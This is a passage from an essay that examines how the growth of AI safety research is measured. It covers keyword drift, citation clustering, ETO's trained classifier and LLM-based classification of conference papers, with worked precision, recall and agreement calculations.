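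Changes in meaning can also lower recall. One reader of Grietzer and Jha's essay recommended "AInotkilleveryoneism" for work on preventing an AI takeover, because "alignment" had become too broad. That word is unlikely to appear in many abstracts, but if researchers replaced "alignment" with a narrower term, older queries would start to miss their papers.

Authors may add a popular term to work that already had another name. AAAI, a large general AI conference, announced a special track on AI alignment for its 2026 meeting. The track's topics included robustness, interpretability and governance, which already had their own literatures, so an author with a robustness paper now had a reason to mention alignment in the abstract.

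Relabelling a robustness paper as safety work raises the count without any new kind of research. The effect on recall and precision depends on whether the field is defined to include robustness. If it is, the query now matches a safety paper it used to miss, so recall rises. If it isn't, the query matches another false positive, so precision falls.

### How drift distorts growth

The number of papers a query flags equals the true number times recall, divided by precision. Dividing the figure for a later year by the figure for an earlier one gives:

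**measured growth = true growth × (recall ÷ precision at the end) ÷ (recall ÷ precision at the start)**

The last two terms cancel if precision and recall stay the same, or if both change by the same factor. Otherwise the growth rate is wrong. In this invented case, precision halves while recall improves:

| | Start | End | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged papers | 100 | 2,000 | 20 times |
| Precision | 0.8 | 0.4 | |
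| Correctly flagged papers | 80 | 800 | 10 times |
| Recall | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
| True number of papers | 160 | 1,000 | 6.25 times |

The query exaggerates growth by a factor of 3.2. Falling precision accounts for a factor of 2 and rising recall for a factor of 1.6. Removing the irrelevant papers by hand would correct only for precision. The count would still overstate growth, at tenfold, because the query found half of the relevant papers at the start and four-fifths at the end.

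Rising recall may well explain part of the almost twentyfold increase that Azmi and colleagues found in Scopus between 2017 and 2024. If precision stayed the same but the proportion of safety papers using one of their search phrases doubled, true growth would be about tenfold. Nobody has measured that proportion, so the real correction could be larger or smaller.

Keyword counts can also understate a field's growth, because precision tends to rise as the field takes up more of a corpus. Reporting a share instead of a count doesn't fix this, because the numerator contains the same errors.

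### Whether to count preference training

Papers about training language models on human preferences are among the hardest to decide whether to count. Many of them call this training alignment, so the decision affects the measured precision of a keyword search. The decision also depends on what the field is for, which people disagree about.

One argument for counting papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as safety research is that safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the method in 2017, to teach a system a goal that people could recognise but not easily write down. RLHF is also a starting point for research on oversight, which asks how people can give useful feedback on work they cannot fully check. Lin and colleagues list RLHF among the methods for aligning AI with human values, which they place within AI safety.

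But preference training has obvious commercial value. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* credits it with helping to turn base language models, which only continue a text, into assistants that follow instructions. A company would want that even if it didn't care about safety. Following instructions isn't necessarily safe, either. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that training a model to imitate good responses can teach it to write a phishing email as well as a tutorial.

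Grietzer and Jha describe the disagreement as a culture clash. Many mainstream researchers regard making models more reliable at their tasks as alignment work, while people focused on AI takeover dismiss it as "safety-washed capabilities research". Grietzer and Jha want each side to explain how it thinks progress on reliability relates to preventing takeover. Reliability work belongs in even a fairly narrow count if getting models to obey reliably is a step towards controlling much more capable systems. There is less reason to include it if it mainly makes models more useful and a dangerous model could learn to behave well in training anyway.

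*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, and found that many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capabilities and training compute. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. The paper recommended defining AI safety research as goals that can be empirically separated from general capabilities.

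That test is useful for choosing benchmarks but hard to use for classifying papers. A correlation across models does not show what a particular training method contributes, and an abstract rarely gives enough data to check. A problem can also be important to safety even if more capable models handle it better. For example, a medical chatbot that gives fewer dangerous answers is safer regardless of what caused the improvement.

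*What Is AI Safety?*, published the following year, offers a different criterion, which is whether the research aims to prevent or reduce harm. A paper that uses preference training to reduce dangerous advice would count, but one that uses the same algorithm to make answers more concise would not. This seems closer to how most people would sort the papers, but it depends on authors' stated aims, which they can adjust to suit a conference.

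Preference training also faces a technical objection. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* summarises a 2025 argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that preferences are only proxies for values, norms and reasons, and cannot themselves serve as alignment targets. Even if this is correct, work on preference training still belongs to the field, because research on a flawed solution is still research on the problem.

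Including or excluding preference training can change a total noticeably without overturning a trend. *Whose Safety?* counts 2,182 safety papers, of which 398, or 18%, are mainly about alignment training, the category closest to preference training. Removing them would leave 1,784. Even if all 398 appeared in 2025, removing them would still leave that year's count at 26 times the 2020 figure, instead of 38 times. A simple keyword count might change more, because it would also include preference-training papers that this study did not classify as safety. Publishing totals with and without preference training would let readers see the difference.

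### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of flagged papers from every year. With a sample of 100 papers and an estimated precision of 0.4, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. In the invented case above, that uncertainty alone would put true growth between 4.7-fold and 7.8-fold, which is imprecise but far better than reporting 20-fold growth.

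Checking recall for each year is harder because it requires a separate set of relevant papers for each one. Roytburg and Miller used 75 safety papers as a test. If these were spread evenly over the six years they studied, there would be about 12 a year, and finding or missing one more paper would change that year's recall by about 8 percentage points. Their keywords also came from recent surveys, and such keywords are likely to match current vocabulary better than the terms researchers used when the field was smaller.

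Adding search terms as they appear helps recall but can create false growth. If a researcher adds "jailbreak" and "RLHF" for recent years without looking for older names of similar work, recall improves only at the end of the series. It is safer to compile one list of old and new terms and apply it to every year, so that "AI alignment" is searched alongside "friendly AI" and "provably beneficial AI". A single list still has problems, because an old term can acquire a new meaning. Christiano used "AI control" for the general problem of keeping AI from pursuing the wrong goals, whereas researchers now often use "control" for safeguards that should work even if a model is misaligned.

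Excluding other known senses of a keyword raises precision but lowers recall somewhat. Adding NOT "word alignment" to a query would remove many translation papers, but also any paper on aligning chatbots that uses word alignment. Dropping whole topics has the same drawback. Dönmez and Falenska removed groups of papers on medicine and code generation, and a few of those papers may have been about making medical chatbots or coding assistants safe.

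A language model can use the context instead. *Whose Safety?* used one because "alignment" can refer to image registration as well as human values. Studies that use a model can still depend on keywords, though. After filtering papers with a language model, Roytburg and Miller scored each one by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by its safety and ethics matches combined. If safety researchers start using more ethics vocabulary, their papers will move from "pure" safety to "mixed" under this scheme, even if the research stays the same.

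Researchers can measure the drift itself with text embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. In *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field*, Zhu, Xu and Rudzicz (2020) trained separate embeddings on each year of a collection of 37,464 arXiv AI papers from 2007 to 2016. They then converted the yearly embeddings to a common scale, a step they call alignment.

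To track a word, they chose two reference words and calculated its position between them each year:

**position = log (similarity to first reference word ÷ similarity to second reference word)**

A positive number means the word is closer to the first reference word. The slope of a line fitted through the yearly positions gives the direction and speed of the change. "Deep", for example, moved away from "rigorous" and towards "neural", with a noticeable jump in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet greatly improved on earlier image classifiers.

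The same method could place "alignment" between "translation" and "preferences". But it assumes that the reference words keep their meanings, and "preferences" may not have. It also measures a word's average use, whereas the growth formula needs the fraction of flagged papers that belong to the field. An embedding could therefore show that precision has probably changed, but people would still have to read papers to find out by how much.

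Other studies suggest that embeddings can detect real changes but don't always improve on simpler methods. *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence* (2022) identified 2,910 changes of meaning in language research, including the shift of "attention" towards its neural-network sense around 2015. In *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), experts judged terms from scientific papers. In astrophysics, they considered 30 of the top 50 terms picked out by embeddings to be real trends, compared with 31 for a method based on term frequency, but the embeddings found some important terms that the frequency method missed, such as "primordial black holes".

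No published study appears to measure how the meanings of both "alignment" and "safety" have changed across AI research papers. Zhu and colleagues' data end in 2016, before most of the change described here. Wilfley and colleagues come closest, but they studied a single company, and mostly its website. Anyone using these words to estimate the field's growth therefore has no ready-made correction and has to measure precision and recall for their own query.

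## Citation clusters and the trained classifier at Georgetown's CSET

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, was founded in 2019. Finding AI papers was then an unsolved problem, according to Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*. Because keyword queries can become outdated, CSET also grouped papers by citations and trained models to identify relevant ones. It has applied both methods to AI safety. Semafor reports that CSET has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is a major advocate of AI safety.

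Both methods use the Merged Academic Corpus, which CSET maintains with ETO. Because the corpus covers every field, researchers can compare safety papers with AI research as a whole. But its contents have changed a lot. Four of the six sources that supplied it in early 2022, including Web of Science and China's main academic database, are no longer part of it.

### Finding safety research on a map of citations

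The Map of Science, an online tool that CSET launched in October 2021, sorts the corpus into clusters of papers that often cite one another. CSET (2023) reported over 85,000 clusters.

The method treats each citation as a link between two papers. The Leiden algorithm tries many ways of dividing the papers into clusters and keeps the one with the highest modularity, a score that is high when papers have many links within their own cluster and few to other clusters. Because chance affects the result, ETO runs the algorithm five times and discards any link whose two papers land in the same cluster in fewer than three runs. It then clusters the papers again using the remaining links. Finally, it breaks up clusters of fewer than 50 papers and moves each paper to the cluster it is most strongly connected to.

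Citation clustering doesn't require anyone to choose search terms, so changes in vocabulary affect it less than they affect a keyword query. If researchers stop writing "friendly AI" and start writing "alignment", clustering can still group the newer papers with the older ones they cite.

Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya used the map to look for AI safety research in a 2022 brief for CSET. They covered robustness, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be from people's behaviour or feedback. They worked in four steps:

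1. They chose 25 keywords, such as "adversarial example", "explainab*" and "corrigibility". They left out "distributional shift" because many areas of machine learning use it.
2. They listed the clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. There were 42.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to focus on a safety topic.
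4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13, and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of papers seemed relevant.

Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated proportion relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors | 967 | 82% |
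| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine-learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people, mostly by demonstration | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour and human feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
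| Reward learning | People teaching robots and giving them feedback | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The brief gives two different relevance estimates for each of the last two clusters, without explaining why. Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated relevance gives about 12,700 relevant papers with the higher estimates and 12,400 with the lower ones. Precision was therefore 82% to 84%, though each cluster's estimate has a margin of error of 10 percentage points.

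Because the threshold is 5%, up to 95% of a cluster's papers could lack every keyword and still be counted, provided people judged the cluster relevant. A keyword count would exclude those papers.

### Why a cluster is not a field

Papers can cite one another because they share a topic, but also because they share a method or a language, or because their authors know each other. The largest reward-learning cluster is mostly about robots that copy human demonstrations. Toner and Acharya call including it a borderline decision, because much of this work seemed to have other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

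Relevant papers also end up in other clusters. By the brief's estimates, the five clusters dropped in the last step held about 530 relevant papers. Nobody has counted the relevant papers in more general clusters. For example, a paper on reward learning that mostly cites work on deep reinforcement learning may be in a general cluster on that subject.

One particularly awkward omission is the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which was in none of the eight clusters. It was in a cluster of 1,268 works on AI's risks and future, along with Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Toner and Acharya described this cluster in an appendix but left it out of their total because fewer than half of its papers were about AI.

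The clusters' growth is also hard to interpret as the growth of a field. The three robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014 and began growing quickly around 2017. But the paper that introduced adversarial examples appeared in 2014, and one cluster devoted almost entirely to them holds 72% of the robustness papers, so the curve mostly shows the rise of that one topic. Older research on noisy or unfamiliar data is probably in other clusters.

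Toner and Acharya compared their 15,197 papers with the more than 1.9 million in all clusters where most papers are about AI. The ratio is 0.8%, so they concluded that safety may make up less than 1% of AI research. They didn't look for fairness, bias or other areas of safety, so this figure would be too low under a broad definition of safety even if the clusters had captured their three areas perfectly.

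Nobody can simply extend the count to later years, because the clusters have changed. A major update in August 2021 replaced the eight clusters before the brief came out, so Toner and Acharya could only list the most similar new ones. The clusters changed again in December 2025. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that citation links alone had sometimes joined papers on very different subjects, so the map now also uses the similarity of titles and abstracts. The nearly 92,000 new clusters do not correspond one-to-one to the old ones. Using the text should make the clusters more coherent, but it also makes them more sensitive to changes in vocabulary.

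ETO says the present clusters are a snapshot and can't be used to track how clusters changed over time. New topics are also slow to get their own clusters, because papers less than 1,000 days old aren't used to form them. ETO last redrew the clusters in the second half of 2025, so it placed papers from about spring 2023 onwards in clusters formed from older papers. Those newer papers include much of the research on chatbot safety.

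### Four ways to find AI papers

CSET has never published a comparison of methods for finding safety papers, but it has published one for AI papers in general. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, tested four methods:

- A keyword search used 104 English and 35 Chinese terms.
- A field-of-study method compared each paper's text with text about academic subjects, drawn from Wikipedia and the sources it cites. A paper counted as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three closest subfields.
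- A classifier learned from arXiv, where authors choose subject categories and volunteer editors check them. Papers in any of six categories, including computer vision and robotics, served as examples of AI research.
- The cluster method counted every paper in a cluster if most of the cluster's papers appeared to be about AI.

They ran all four on 72.6 million publications from 2010 onwards. They measured recall on 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences, because a good method should find nearly all of these. They also checked precision and recall against arXiv's categories.

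| Method | AI papers found in the corpus | Recall on conference papers | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 50% | 79% | 62% |
| Field of study | 2.72 million | 44% | 80% | 64% |
| arXiv-trained classifier | 2.71 million | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Citation clusters | 1.73 million | 76% | 89% | 72% |

The classifier did best, and Schoeberl and colleagues recommend it for papers in English. It had some advantages in these tests because it was trained on arXiv's own categories and its training data included many of the conference papers, though its arXiv scores come from papers held out of training. The cluster method also relied on an earlier version of the classifier to identify which English papers in each cluster were about AI.

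The field-of-study method and the classifier produced almost identical totals, but only 56% of the papers found by either were found by both. Together, the four methods flagged about 5 million papers, but all four agreed on only 595,000. Similar totals from two methods are therefore weak evidence that either has found the right papers. The choice of method also affected comparisons between countries. The share of papers with a Chinese affiliation ranged from 35% with clusters to 44% with keywords.

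arXiv has categories for AI but not for AI safety, which is a much smaller and less established subject, so a classifier for safety papers has no ready-made labels to learn from.

### How ETO built its safety classifier

ETO started from its broad definition of AI safety and gave its staff rules for borderline cases.

| Ordinarily counts as AI safety | Ordinarily does not |
|---|---|
| Methods for making an AI system follow utilitarian values | Arguments that utilitarianism is the best ethical theory |
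| Monitoring and controlling AI systems | Using AI to prevent crime or detect computer intrusions |
| Bias in training data that affects a system's behaviour | Responsible production of training data, if it doesn't affect the system's behaviour |
| Harm that follows directly from a system's actions | Indirect effects, such as AI eventually destabilising some governments |

The definition also includes reward specification (giving a system the right goal), coordination between AI systems and people, and the training of users and developers. It excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. Papers that stress better benchmark scores or mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. The rule is to leave out articles whose subject is unclear.

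ETO's staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one relevant or not. Some were ordinary AI articles from the corpus, and others came from conferences, workshops and repositories connected to safety.

A few thousand examples are not many for training a text classifier, and reading more articles would have taken a lot of time, so ETO used weak supervision, in which many rough rules label articles automatically. To give two invented examples, one rule might label an article as safety research if its abstract contains "adversarial attack", and another might reject articles published before a certain year. Each rule can be wrong fairly often, as long as the combined result is useful.

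ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 and split the data into training (70%), development (15%) and validation (15%) sets. Its staff used the development set to write or select 83 rules, each with a precision of at least 74% on that set. Of these, 69 matched words, text patterns or date ranges in the title, abstract, place of publication or year. The other 14 depended on whether an article belonged to certain groups of articles with similar wording. These groups were based on text and are unrelated to the Map of Science's citation clusters.

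At least one rule applied to 99% of the development articles, and the average article received about five labels. The rules conflicted on 10.5% of articles. ETO combined the rules' output into a single "weak" label for each article and used those labels to train a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the probability that an article is relevant. It then ran the model on all the AI articles in the corpus with an English title or abstract.

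CSET counts an article only if the arXiv-trained classifier marks it as AI and the safety classifier marks it as safety, which can lower recall. The safety classifier caught about 80% of relevant articles in validation, and the AI classifier caught 81% of conference papers and 87% of the AI papers on arXiv. If their misses were independent, the two together would find only 65% to 70% of safety papers.

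Reliance on keyword rules also leaves the classifier vulnerable to changes in vocabulary. The final model can learn which other words tend to accompany the keywords, so it may recognise an article that contains none of the keywords. But it learned those associations from articles available when ETO built it for the Research Almanac's launch in May 2023, and ETO's change log records no retraining since then. Papers on safety problems that became prominent later may use words the model did not learn to associate with safety, which would lower recall over time.

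Rules based on dates could distort the measured growth more directly. If a rule treats recent articles as more likely to be about safety, and the trained model learns that association, some of the measured growth comes from the rule. ETO's documentation doesn't list the rules, so it is hard to tell whether this effect is large.

### What the validation scores can and can't tell

On the validation set, the classifier's precision was 73.1% and its recall was 79.8%. ETO also reports F1, which combines the two:

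**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

That gives 2 × 0.731 × 0.798 ÷ 1.529 = 0.763, or 76.3%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, which makes it more useful than an ordinary average. If 2% of articles were relevant, a classifier that flagged every article would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%. Their average would be 51%, but F1 would be 4%.

These scores probably don't hold for the whole corpus, because the validation articles were very different from it. If they did, the count of 45,000 flagged articles would need only a small correction, to about 41,000 (45,000 × 0.731 / 0.798).

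ETO reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%, which is the average of the F1 scores for relevant and irrelevant articles. This implies an F1 of 88.7% for irrelevant articles. ETO's figures are consistent only if about 31% of the labelled validation articles were relevant. Out of 1,000 such articles, 309 would be relevant. The classifier would correctly flag 246 of these and wrongly flag 91 of the 691 irrelevant ones, or 13%.

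That error rate can't apply to the whole corpus. ETO's current tables imply that it contains about 1.84 million AI articles from 2019 to 2024. Wrongly flagging 13% of the irrelevant ones would produce well over 200,000 false positives, but the classifier flagged only about 56,000 articles in total. Most likely, the labelled articles included many difficult cases from safety-related venues, whereas most AI papers, such as one on detecting diseased crops, are easy to reject.

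Precision in the corpus therefore depends on a much smaller error rate that ETO hasn't reported. Suppose that the classifier flags 2,000 of 100,000 AI articles and finds 79.8% of the relevant ones:

| Irrelevant articles wrongly flagged | False positives among the 2,000 | Precision | True share of safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98 | 95% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 200 | 491 | 75% | 1.9% |
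| 1 in 100 | 987 | 51% | 1.3% |

If the classifier wrongly flagged one in every hundred irrelevant articles, about half of the articles it flagged would be irrelevant, because irrelevant articles far outnumber relevant ones. For precision to match the published 73.1%, the error rate would have to be about 1 in 180.

The validation scores are also somewhat imprecise. If ETO split its labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest, the validation set contained about 420 articles, of which about 130 were relevant. Precision and recall would each have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

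The labels are also uncertain. If 31% of the 256 double-labelled articles were relevant, two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 57% of the time. The actual labellers agreed 75% of the time, which is clearly better than chance, but another team applying the same definition could easily get a different total. Reading a random sample of flagged articles from each year would show how precise the classifier is, at least under ETO's definition.

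### Changes between releases

ETO has published safety figures for three overlapping periods.

| Period | Safety articles | American share | Number of American articles | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | About 12,000 | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | About 13,500 | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% |

The last total is inferred from the American count and share in ETO's current table, which imply 55,000 to 58,000 articles, allowing for rounding. The Chinese figures are consistent with this range.

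Growth was 315% from 2017 to 2022 and 312% from 2018 to 2023, or about 33% a year in both cases. The difference between two releases' totals doesn't show how many articles a new year added. The second release's total was 15,000 higher than the first's, although it dropped 2017, which had about 1,800 articles, and added 2023. If no other year's count had changed, 2023 would have had about 16,800 articles, more than twice as many as 2022. ETO did report an especially big jump that year, but with 312% growth, 2018 would have had about 4,100 articles, more than twice as many as 2017. ETO's newer data probably also raised the counts for some earlier years. ETO warns that the latest two years in any release may be materially incomplete.

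The same calculation for the next release puts 2024 at about 15,000 articles, fewer than in 2023. This apparent decline could easily come from a change of sources. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that dropping Web of Science removed roughly 7% of the publications in the corpus. Reducing the earlier safety counts by 7% would raise the 2024 figure to about 18,000 and eliminate the decline.

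Changes in the data must also explain part of the fall in the American share. In the current table, the number of American safety articles grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the American total, but it fell from about 13,500 to 11,829.

Removing Web of Science can explain only part of this. ETO found the loss was fairly uniform across regions and fields, and a uniform loss would lower the counts without changing the shares. ETO also replaced most of its suppliers' affiliation data with the output of its own system for matching authors' institutions to organisations and countries. This added more than 3.5 million country affiliations but also corrected errors, which lowered some publication counts. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2019–2024 figures build on these changes.

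Taking 7% off 13,500 leaves about 12,600 American articles. At the growth rate in the current table, 2024 would have about 1,100 more than 2018, for a total of 13,700, or 24% of all safety articles. By this rough calculation, faster growth elsewhere could account for about six of the nine points between 30% and 21%. The other three would have to come from revised affiliations or some other change in the data.

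The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, looks even less like a real change. American articles increased by only about 1,500 between those releases, while the total increased by 15,000. If the data for earlier years had stayed the same, Americans would have contributed to only about 13% of the safety articles in 2023, compared with 40% over the previous six years, and such a sudden drop is hard to believe.

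Changes that affected all AI research equally can't explain the whole fall, though. ETO put the American share of all AI articles at 18% for 2017–2022 and now puts it at 14% for 2019–2024. Even if changes in the data caused that entire decline, a proportional decline in safety would have taken the American share of safety papers only from 40% to 31%. Either the revisions affected safety papers more than other AI papers, or other countries' safety research really did grow faster.

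The growth rates within the current release are better evidence, because ETO calculated them all from the same data. Indian safety articles grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024, and Chinese ones also grew much faster than American ones. The American lead has therefore narrowed considerably, though the drop from 40% to 21% is a poor measure of how much.

### The "2% of AI research" headline

ETO's best-known finding is that safety makes up only about 2% of AI research. This is the share of English-language AI articles in the corpus over six years that the safety classifier flags. A narrower definition of safety would give a smaller share. "AI research" includes applied work in every field, and computer vision alone makes up about a third of it.

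The method used to count AI papers could substantially change the share classed as safety research. The cluster method found 1.73 million AI papers, while the arXiv-trained classifier found 2.71 million. If the number of safety papers stayed the same, a 2% share under the classifier would be about 3% under the cluster method.

The figure also doesn't measure money or staff time. Semafor noted that technology companies would say they build safety into their products, and that OpenAI was not a major contributor in ETO's data. The figure doesn't measure influence either. In the first release, safety articles averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so safety's share of citations was about twice its share of articles.

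Even as a share of articles, 2% was slightly low by ETO's own numbers. About 30,000 safety articles out of 1.2 million AI articles is 2.5%. The current tables imply about 56,000 out of 1.84 million, or 3%.

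## Language models that classify conference papers

Several recent projects give a large language model a written definition of AI safety and have it classify papers from their titles and abstracts. Their counts have grown quickly, in one case from 9 papers in 2019 to 999 in 2026.

### From labelled examples to written definitions

For each paper, a script sends the model a prompt containing the definition, some rules for borderline cases, and the paper's title and abstract. The model returns one class from a fixed list, usually with a short reason. The researchers then count the papers in each class.

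A trained classifier such as ETO's learns to recognize safety research from labeled examples, so people must first label thousands of papers or write rules that label them. A language model has already learned from its training text what "jailbreak" and "fairness" usually mean, so it can apply a definition without labeled examples. To change the definition, researchers can edit the prompt and run the model again, whereas ETO would have to revise its labels and retrain its classifier.

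But labelled examples can also be used to test the model, and ETO held some back to estimate precision and recall. A team that starts from a definition still needs people to label a sample before it can check the model's classifications. The model also fills gaps in the definition from its general knowledge. If a prompt limits safety to "highly capable" systems without saying how capable, the model has to choose a threshold, and it may not choose the same one every time. The reasons it gives help people find mistakes, but they don't always reliably explain why it chose a class.

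### A tracker of three conferences

The LessWrong analysis that found 9 safety papers in 2019 used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026. The model put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

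| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold because safety's share of accepted papers rose 25-fold and the total number of accepted papers rose 4.4-fold (25 × 4.4 ≈ 111). The 4.4-fold figure understates the conferences' growth because the team collected its data before NeurIPS 2026. If NeurIPS accepts about 5,300 papers, as it did in 2025, and 8.3% are about safety, the 2026 count will be around 1,440, or 160 times the 2019 count. Safety's share would still be 25 times as high, so it is the better measure of growth.

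Even the 25-fold rise depends heavily on a few papers from 2019. Measured from 2020, the rise is 12-fold. If the model missed nine safety papers in 2019, about one in 300 of those it rejected, the true rise in share was half as large. For errors in 2026 to have the same effect, about 500 of the 999 papers counted that year would have to be false positives. The best way to check the growth figure would therefore be to have people read the titles and abstracts of the 2,692 papers that the model rejected in 2019.

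False positives are a smaller worry. The model flagged only 9 of 2,701 papers in 2019, so it wrongly flagged at most one in 300 that year. At that rate, about 37 of the 999 papers it flagged in 2026 would be false positives. The rate is probably higher now, because many more ordinary papers are about language models and use words such as "alignment". But it would have to be about 13 times as high for half of the 999 to be false positives.

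The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields. Interpretability is the largest, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses (286). These four make up 73% of the total. Only 9 papers are about control, and 5 are about model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it.

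To see who does this research, the team searched the opening pages and acknowledgements of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders, and a language model checked each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection to at least one of the names. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve had one, or 16%. The number of papers without a connection rose from 4 to 804, and the team concludes that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations.

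It estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 proportion only to about 17%. The list could cause a larger error if it lacks newer organisations. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy has the most credits, in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10.

### A count across ten venues

In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro covered 69,290 papers accepted by ten venues from 2020 to 2025. Four of the venues are general machine-learning conferences, three focus on language research, and three focus on ethics and society. Safety research rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers over the period, with the number of papers growing from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. Ethics research stayed between 5% and 7%, and safety overtook it in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213.

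Silva and Oduro classified the papers in two stages. In the first, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sorted every paper into safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. They instructed it to choose safety or ethics when unsure, because a paper dropped at this stage would not be considered again. This stage produced 3,172 safety papers. In the second, a newer version of the model, given a prompt of about 4,100 words, rated safety as a side note, a joint goal or the main goal of each paper. They removed the papers in which safety was a side note, which left 2,182.

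To check these labels, they gave the same prompts and samples of the papers to a model from another company, Gemma 4 26B. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop a paper at the first stage 98% of the time, after weighting the sample to match the whole corpus. They agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper passed the second stage. Most papers pass, however, so two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

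**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The first stage scored 0.89 and the second 0.46. The second score implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement at that stage. Silva and Oduro call this their weakest label, and it affects the total because the second stage removed 990 safety papers, nearly a third. They also report a score of 0.79 on Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to lopsided labels.

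One of the authors then read the titles and abstracts of the papers on which the models disagreed. At the first stage, the author agreed with DeepSeek in 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, DeepSeek had kept a paper that the author would have dropped. The prompt encouraged this kind of error. At the second stage, the author agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases.

These checks show that the choice of model makes little difference to the overall count. Using Gemma's labels would have kept 12.5% of papers after the first stage instead of 12.1%. But no one labelled a random sample of all the papers, so the study has no estimate of precision or recall. Two models given the same prompt can make the same mistake, and nobody would have looked at the papers where they did.

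### Two counts with one scheme

The tracker's shares are very similar to Silva and Oduro's in the years both cover: 0.7% and 0.5% in 2020, 1.5% for both in 2023, 4.2% and 4.0% in 2024, and 6.1% and 6.4% in 2025. The two teams almost certainly share a category scheme, so this agreement is not the strong evidence it would be if they had worked out their categories separately.

The tracker's safety class is named "AI safety (frontier & misalignment)", and Silva and Oduro's is named "AI Safety: Frontier & Misalignment". Both projects have a class for truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI. All 17 of the tracker's subfields appear among Silva and Oduro's 19, including unusual ones such as AI welfare. Both projects used DeepSeek models. Their totals for accepted papers at the three shared conferences are identical in 2020, 2022 and 2023, but this is weaker evidence of a connection because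 both could have copied the same official proceedings.

Silva and Oduro say they adapted their safety subfields from published research agendas, and their reference list doesn't include the tracker. Perhaps one project borrowed from the other, or both started from the same earlier material. Either way, the agreement between the two projects shows that the scheme gives stable totals with a newer model and a wider set of conferences. It is weak evidence about whether a team with a different definition would find the same growth.

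The subfields agree less well than the totals.

| Subfield | Tracker, 2019–2026 | *Whose Safety?*, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28% | 35% |
| Alignment training | 20% | 18% |
| Adversarial robustness | 13% | 6% |
| Red-teaming | 12% | 19% |
| Safeguards | 9% | 6% |
| Scalable oversight | 7% | 5% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | No such subfield | 4% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2% | 0.5% |

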